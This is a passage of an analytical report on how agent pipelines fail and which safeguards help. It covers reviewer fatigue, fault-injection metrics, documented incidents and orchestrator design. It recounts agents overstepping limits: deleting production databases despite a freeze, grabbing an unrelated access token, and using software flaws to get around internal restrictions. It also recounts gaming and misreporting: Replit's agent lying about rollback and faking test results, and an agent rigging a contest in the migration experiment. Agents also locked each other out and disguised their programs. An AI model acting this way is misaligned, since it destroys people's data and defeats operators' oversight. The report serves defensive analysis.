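Amazon sells Kiro, so the account is also advertising. Although 96.9% of the agent's calls are reads, the rest, about one in 32, could account for nearly all the possible harm. The arrangement is still a good model for the payment pipeline when the bank connection is down. The subagents can read the invoices, check the contracts and draft the orders, and a person can then decide what to send.

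Frequent handovers were normal in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% for fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered that question, many of them probably from the researchers' own networks. The survey closed in October 2025, and agents can now work alone for much longer, so the limits may be looser. Anthropic's later study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that the longest stretches of unattended work in the company's coding product grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

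### When a person is the fallback

A person can call the supplier or find an amendment that nobody has scanned. But a pipeline that relies on people can use up their limited time and attention.

The first concern in handing over to people is their workload. If each held payment takes ten minutes to review, the false denial rate that Jing measured would create about 18.5 hours of work per 1,000 legitimate payments, while PostgresAI's rate would create about half an hour. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending everything to a reviewer who is getting tired can be less safe than sending only some of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before any failure reveals it.

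Response times can also grow. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also approved 42.4% of submissions in the last tenth of their reviews, up from 27.9% in the first tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments. Better code could explain some of this, since the study did not measure quality directly. But one would also expect overloaded reviewers to comment less and take longer to respond.

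Often the person doesn't get enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents' file operations and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for instance showing a command without its effect on the files. "Approve €12,400 to this supplier?" has the same flaw. A useful request would include the contract price of €62, the invoice's due date and the fact that the search for amendments failed. It would also link to the documents and state what happens if nobody answers, which for a payment should be that no money is sent.

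People can approve requests out of habit even when they have the information to judge them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

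Anthropic uses these results to promote its alternative, a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences. Even so, a person may add little as a second check, since the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

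Asking fewer, larger questions may work better. Users rejected 39% of the coding agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that people read the plans, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. In the payment pipeline, one daily brief on all the held invoices would probably get more attention than a prompt for each.

### Measuring whether a pipeline degrades well

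Engineers can measure degradation by injecting faults at several rates and counting how many runs end in each outcome. Suppose two pipelines each process 1,000 invoices and recover from half of all faults. Pipeline A flags 90% of the remaining faults, and pipeline B flags 40%.

| Pipeline and fault rate | Correct | Declared incomplete | Wrong and undetected | Reported as complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
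| A, 10% | 950 | 45 | 5 | 955 |
| A, 20% | 900 | 90 | 10 | 910 |
| B, 10% | 950 | 20 | 30 | 980 |
| B, 20% | 900 | 40 | 60 | 960 |

Pipeline B marks more invoices complete at both fault rates but makes six times as many undetected errors. The test should also include runs without faults, because a pipeline could avoid undetected errors by marking nearly every invoice incomplete.

If the share of declared partial results falls during live operation, there may be fewer faults, or a check may have stopped working. The operator can find out which by comparing a random sample of invoices that the pipeline reported as complete with the signed contracts. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate among these invoices is probably below 1%.

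The same approach works for the people who review held payments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in agents' output, recording how many the reviewer catches, and tracking whether the reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time. In a payment pipeline, the harness must block the planted orders even if the reviewer approves them, so that they never reach the bank.

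## Documented incidents and the safeguards that were missing

Published incidents are better evidence about permissions and recovery than about coordination between agents. Most cases detailed enough to reconstruct involve a single agent with tools, usually a coding agent that deleted something it shouldn't have. They still matter for orchestrated pipelines, because a subagent with access to a bank or a database can make the same mistakes.

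These cases can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many comparable runs went well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security software for AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Obvious failures are also more likely to be reported. A company that loses its database will probably tell people, whereas one that overpays a supplier by €620 may never find out. Few of the failures that Hui and colleagues exposed crashed the program, so the published cases probably leave out most of what goes wrong. Companies also rarely report the disasters that a safeguard prevented.

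The causes of incidents are often disputed. One developer blamed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for repeatedly discarding recent edits, then traced the problem to a tool the developer had built. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents about a "trend of incidents" originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it. Accounts from either side may be biased, because companies that sell AI tools have a reason to understate the tools' role and customers who have lost data have a reason to exaggerate it.

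### Replit and the freeze that existed only as an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs the code. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

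The freeze was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had access to the database. If the platform had enforced the freeze by withdrawing that access, the agent could not have carried out the deletion.

The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent incorrectly claimed a rollback was impossible, and that it also produced fake data and false test results. The news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Accounts differ on who restored the data. Vanlightly, a technology blogger, writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and ran the rollback, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The data was recovered, but the agent's false claim could have made the loss permanent. To learn what can be recovered, an operator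 should rely on the platform's documentation, and preferably a rehearsal, rather than on the agent.

Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable". The company promised to separate development databases from live ones and to improve rollback, according to SFist (2025). Better rollback would only have shortened the recovery, but separation would have prevented the deletion because an agent working on the development database couldn't have reached the live data.

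### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services customers in part of mainland China lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the event, that engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Somarouthu's team also uses Kiro to investigate alarms, but gives it read-only access to the team's cloud accounts.

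Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited, since it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts disagree more about what to call the incident than about what happened. Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and its reply doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both accounts describe the same missing safeguards: the role had broader permissions than it should have, and nobody else had to approve the change, although a second approval was normal practice. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

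Amazon also argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Anyone with the same permissions could have deleted the live environment, but the risk also depends on how readily they would do so, and an engineer might well have hesitated. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. A separate role with narrower permissions for the agent would have prevented the deletion even if the engineer's role was misconfigured.

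The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Read together, these statements show Amazon denying that the earlier outage affected customers, but not that it happened. Reuters placed both outages in December, but the newspaper had originally reported only that they happened within recent months.

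Neither side has explained how the team noticed the fault or why the repair took so long, so the case is weak evidence about detection and recovery.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, one of its coding agents was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, found that two credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

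To do this, the agent searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live storage. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single request took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups on the same volume.

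Accounts of the deletion differ on its date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. The AI Incident Database gives 24 April, which fits Crane's post.

The extent of the data loss is less certain. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* mentions an estimated three months of lost data, while the AI Incident Database records that Railway helped recover data and patched its safeguards. The three-month figure probably describes the loss before that recovery. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, according to Cyber Security News.

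When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model can write a convincing account of its motives without any record of them, so the harness's log of tool calls is better evidence. If the list is accurate, more instructions would have made little difference, because the agent broke rules it already had.

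Crane blames systemic failures at two vendors. Railway's token was too powerful, and a confirmation step before deleting live storage could have stopped the request. But PocketOS had also left the token in code the agent could read. Removing it would have blocked this route, and limiting its permissions to managing web domains would have prevented the agent from using it to delete storage. With backups stored elsewhere, PocketOS could have restored its data without depending on Railway, though the deletion would still have happened.

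Agents with too much access have continued to cause damage. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season.

### A cleanup script that followed the links

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock options data. The agent was to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The last task was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

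*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most precise reconstruction of how Claude deleted 48,000 files. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the real project and deleted the files it found there.

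| Files deleted | Number |
|---|---|
| In the old mirror, as intended | 7,332 |
| In the live project | 48,218 |
| Total | 55,550 |

The script ran for 103 seconds and processed about 540 files a second. It also damaged the project's Git history, which still listed thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine.

The agent itself reported the damage and told the developer to stop and read its message, but the script had already finished by then. Its response was still much better than that of Replit's agent, which misled its user about recovery.

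All of these details come from the developer. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relied on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The mechanism is plausible, however. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the error to the agent's failure to recognise the links. Because the agent wrote the error into a script, a reviewer or a test could have found it before the script ran.

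A check that allowed deletions only under the mirror's path could still have let the script through, because a file reached through a junction has a path that seems to lie inside the mirror. The check has to resolve each path to its actual location. A trial run on a small mirror with one junction would also have exposed the mistake. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but according to Antipov the built-in version doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux.

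### Agents that share a workspace

The newsletter spikelab describes one of the few published incidents involving several agents. Its author ran several Claude Code sessions on one Git project, and the sessions shared an index, the file in which Git lists what the next commit will contain. Simultaneous writes could corrupt the index, and an automatic commit could then treat every file missing from it as deleted.

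The author added two checks. Before a session adds files, a script rebuilds the index if it lists fewer than half the files it should. Before each automatic save, another script blocks the save if it would delete more than ten files and deletions outnumber additions. These checks catch the damage, but the author considers them weaker than removing the cause by giving each session its own working copy and index.

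Separate copies postpone some conflicts instead of removing them, because someone eventually has to combine the work. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online game, with a separate machine for each agent and a shared code repository. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because they stuck to their own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. No data was lost, but much of the older models' work was wasted.

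### Three agents with contradictory assignments

Anthropic ran an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program in different languages. Behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment. Each copy worked in Claude Code on its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth machine. Anthropic did 120 runs per model and followed each for four hours.

In the conflicts that followed, some agents also disguised their programs so that the others wouldn't find and stop them.

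Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed to a solution.

| Model | Outcome of the runs |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by force at first and then by truce |
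| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked out the others |

Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster. An operator who checked only the final state would miss such action, because a Mythos 5 run that ended in a truce could have included a lockout of the live system an hour earlier.

Agents can also reach a truce without reaching the right result. In many of the successful runs, they removed their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene, which is close to a safe stop. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the conflict themselves with a performance contest between the languages, a decision that the people who gave the instructions should have made. The agent working in Rust considered measures that would look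 neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the other two gave up their assignments.

The assignments were incompatible before any agent started work. The experiment had no orchestrator to detect this, but a pipeline's orchestrator could check for it.

```
before starting a new assignment:
    list what it will change and what state it should leave behind
    for each assignment that is still running:
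        if both change the same thing:
            if both results can hold: run them one after the other
            else: hold the new assignment
                  pause the running one
                  show both to the person responsible
```

Ordinary code can do the first comparison, which only involves finding the same machine, file or invoice number on two lists. Deciding whether two results are compatible may require a model or a person. If the orchestrator can't determine this, it should treat the assignments as incompatible, because a short delay does much less harm than a conflict on a live system.

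The list only works if every agent's assignments are on it. Suppose one employee tells the pipeline to pay the valve supplier today, while another uses a second pipeline to freeze payments to that supplier during a dispute. Neither orchestrator can detect the conflict. The check then has to be built into the shared resource, such as the payment tool, which could reject orders for a supplier with an active freeze. The agents must not be able to remove that block. In Anthropic's experiment, those agents had administrator rights and could have treated it as another obstacle.

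### Which safeguards would have changed the outcome

The table estimates what each safeguard would have done if it had been in place and working.

| Safeguard | Replit | AWS | PocketOS | 48,000 files | Three migrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More instructions to the agent | No difference | Unclear | No difference | No difference | Limited it, if they said to stop and ask |
| Access only to what the task needs | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented, if it checked where links lead | Limited |
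| A person's approval before each deletion or release | Probably prevented | Probably prevented | Probably prevented | Probably no difference | Limited |
| A recent backup in a separate place | Limited | Possibly limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Retries and checkpoints of the agent's own state | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| A check for conflicting assignments | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | Prevented |

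Extra instructions would have been a weak safeguard, because three of the agents had already received an instruction or rule against what they did. Retries and checkpoints would not have helped, because the harmful actions succeeded. They would only have restored an agent that crashed, which might have let it finish the deletion.

The entries for human approval are optimistic because they depend on the reviewer reading the request carefully, which most people in Anthropic's test of permission prompts apparently didn't do. In the case of the 48,000 files, even a careful reviewer might have approved the request, because it would have been to delete an old mirror, as the task required. A reviewer who saw only one of the three migrations would have found that it matched its assignment.

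Restricting access looks like the best safeguard partly because of which incidents get published. Adding the overpaid valve invoice would change the table, because the payment subagent was allowed to pay that supplier and a backup can't bring the money back. Only a check against the amendment would have stopped the payment. The four real deletions provide no evidence about that kind of check, voting, or the arrangement of agents. An operator who relied on these incidents alone would put a lot of effort into preventing deletions and very little into detecting plausible wrong answers.

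### When the automation becomes part of the incident

A natural response to these cases is to add agents that watch the system and repair faults as they appear. The software developer Boris Tane proposes that agents respond first to every alarm and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Tane has founded a company based on this idea.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that some teams will rely on agents to handle faults and that this will often work. The argument against doing so starts from Ashby's law, a principle in control theory that a controller must be complex enough to match the range of situations it handles. Agents are complex enough to deal with many kinds of fault, but that complexity also makes their behaviour hard for people to predict. Hochstein cites the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes as cases where the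 unexpected behaviour of complex control systems contributed to disaster.

Hochstein fears an incident that starts with a fault the agents can't repair. They don't recognise this, so they keep trying and make things worse. People who step in later must understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed since, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

This is a prediction, and Hochstein doesn't cite a case that follows the whole sequence, but parts of it have already happened. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database while trying to fix a credential mismatch. In the migration experiment, agents left programs running that kept undoing the others' work, and such a program could undo a human engineer's repair in the same way. Hochstein also cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in a way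 no colleague would consider reasonable, using previously unknown software flaws to get around internal restrictions.

A safeguard can also introduce a fault. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic switch to a different model, itself a safety measure, may have contributed to the deletion. Because the new model takes over in the middle of a task, operators who use such a switch should test the handover as well as each model's performance alone.

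Hochstein's argument is strongest against responders that can change the system. An agent that only reads data, like the one in Somarouthu's account, can still mislead the engineer with a wrong diagnosis, but it does not change the system. Speed can be a reason to let agents act, since a nine-second deletion is over before anyone can read an alert. But such a fast response should be simple and easy to reverse, such as blocking further deletions, and ordinary code can do that.

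In the payment pipeline, an automated responder could be allowed to hold any payment that looks wrong, but not to release payments, change account numbers or resend orders. The accounts staff would also need a way to stop all payments without going through the orchestrator, such as cancelling the payment program's bank credentials. The responder shouldn't be able to restore those credentials, because it might treat their loss as a fault to repair.
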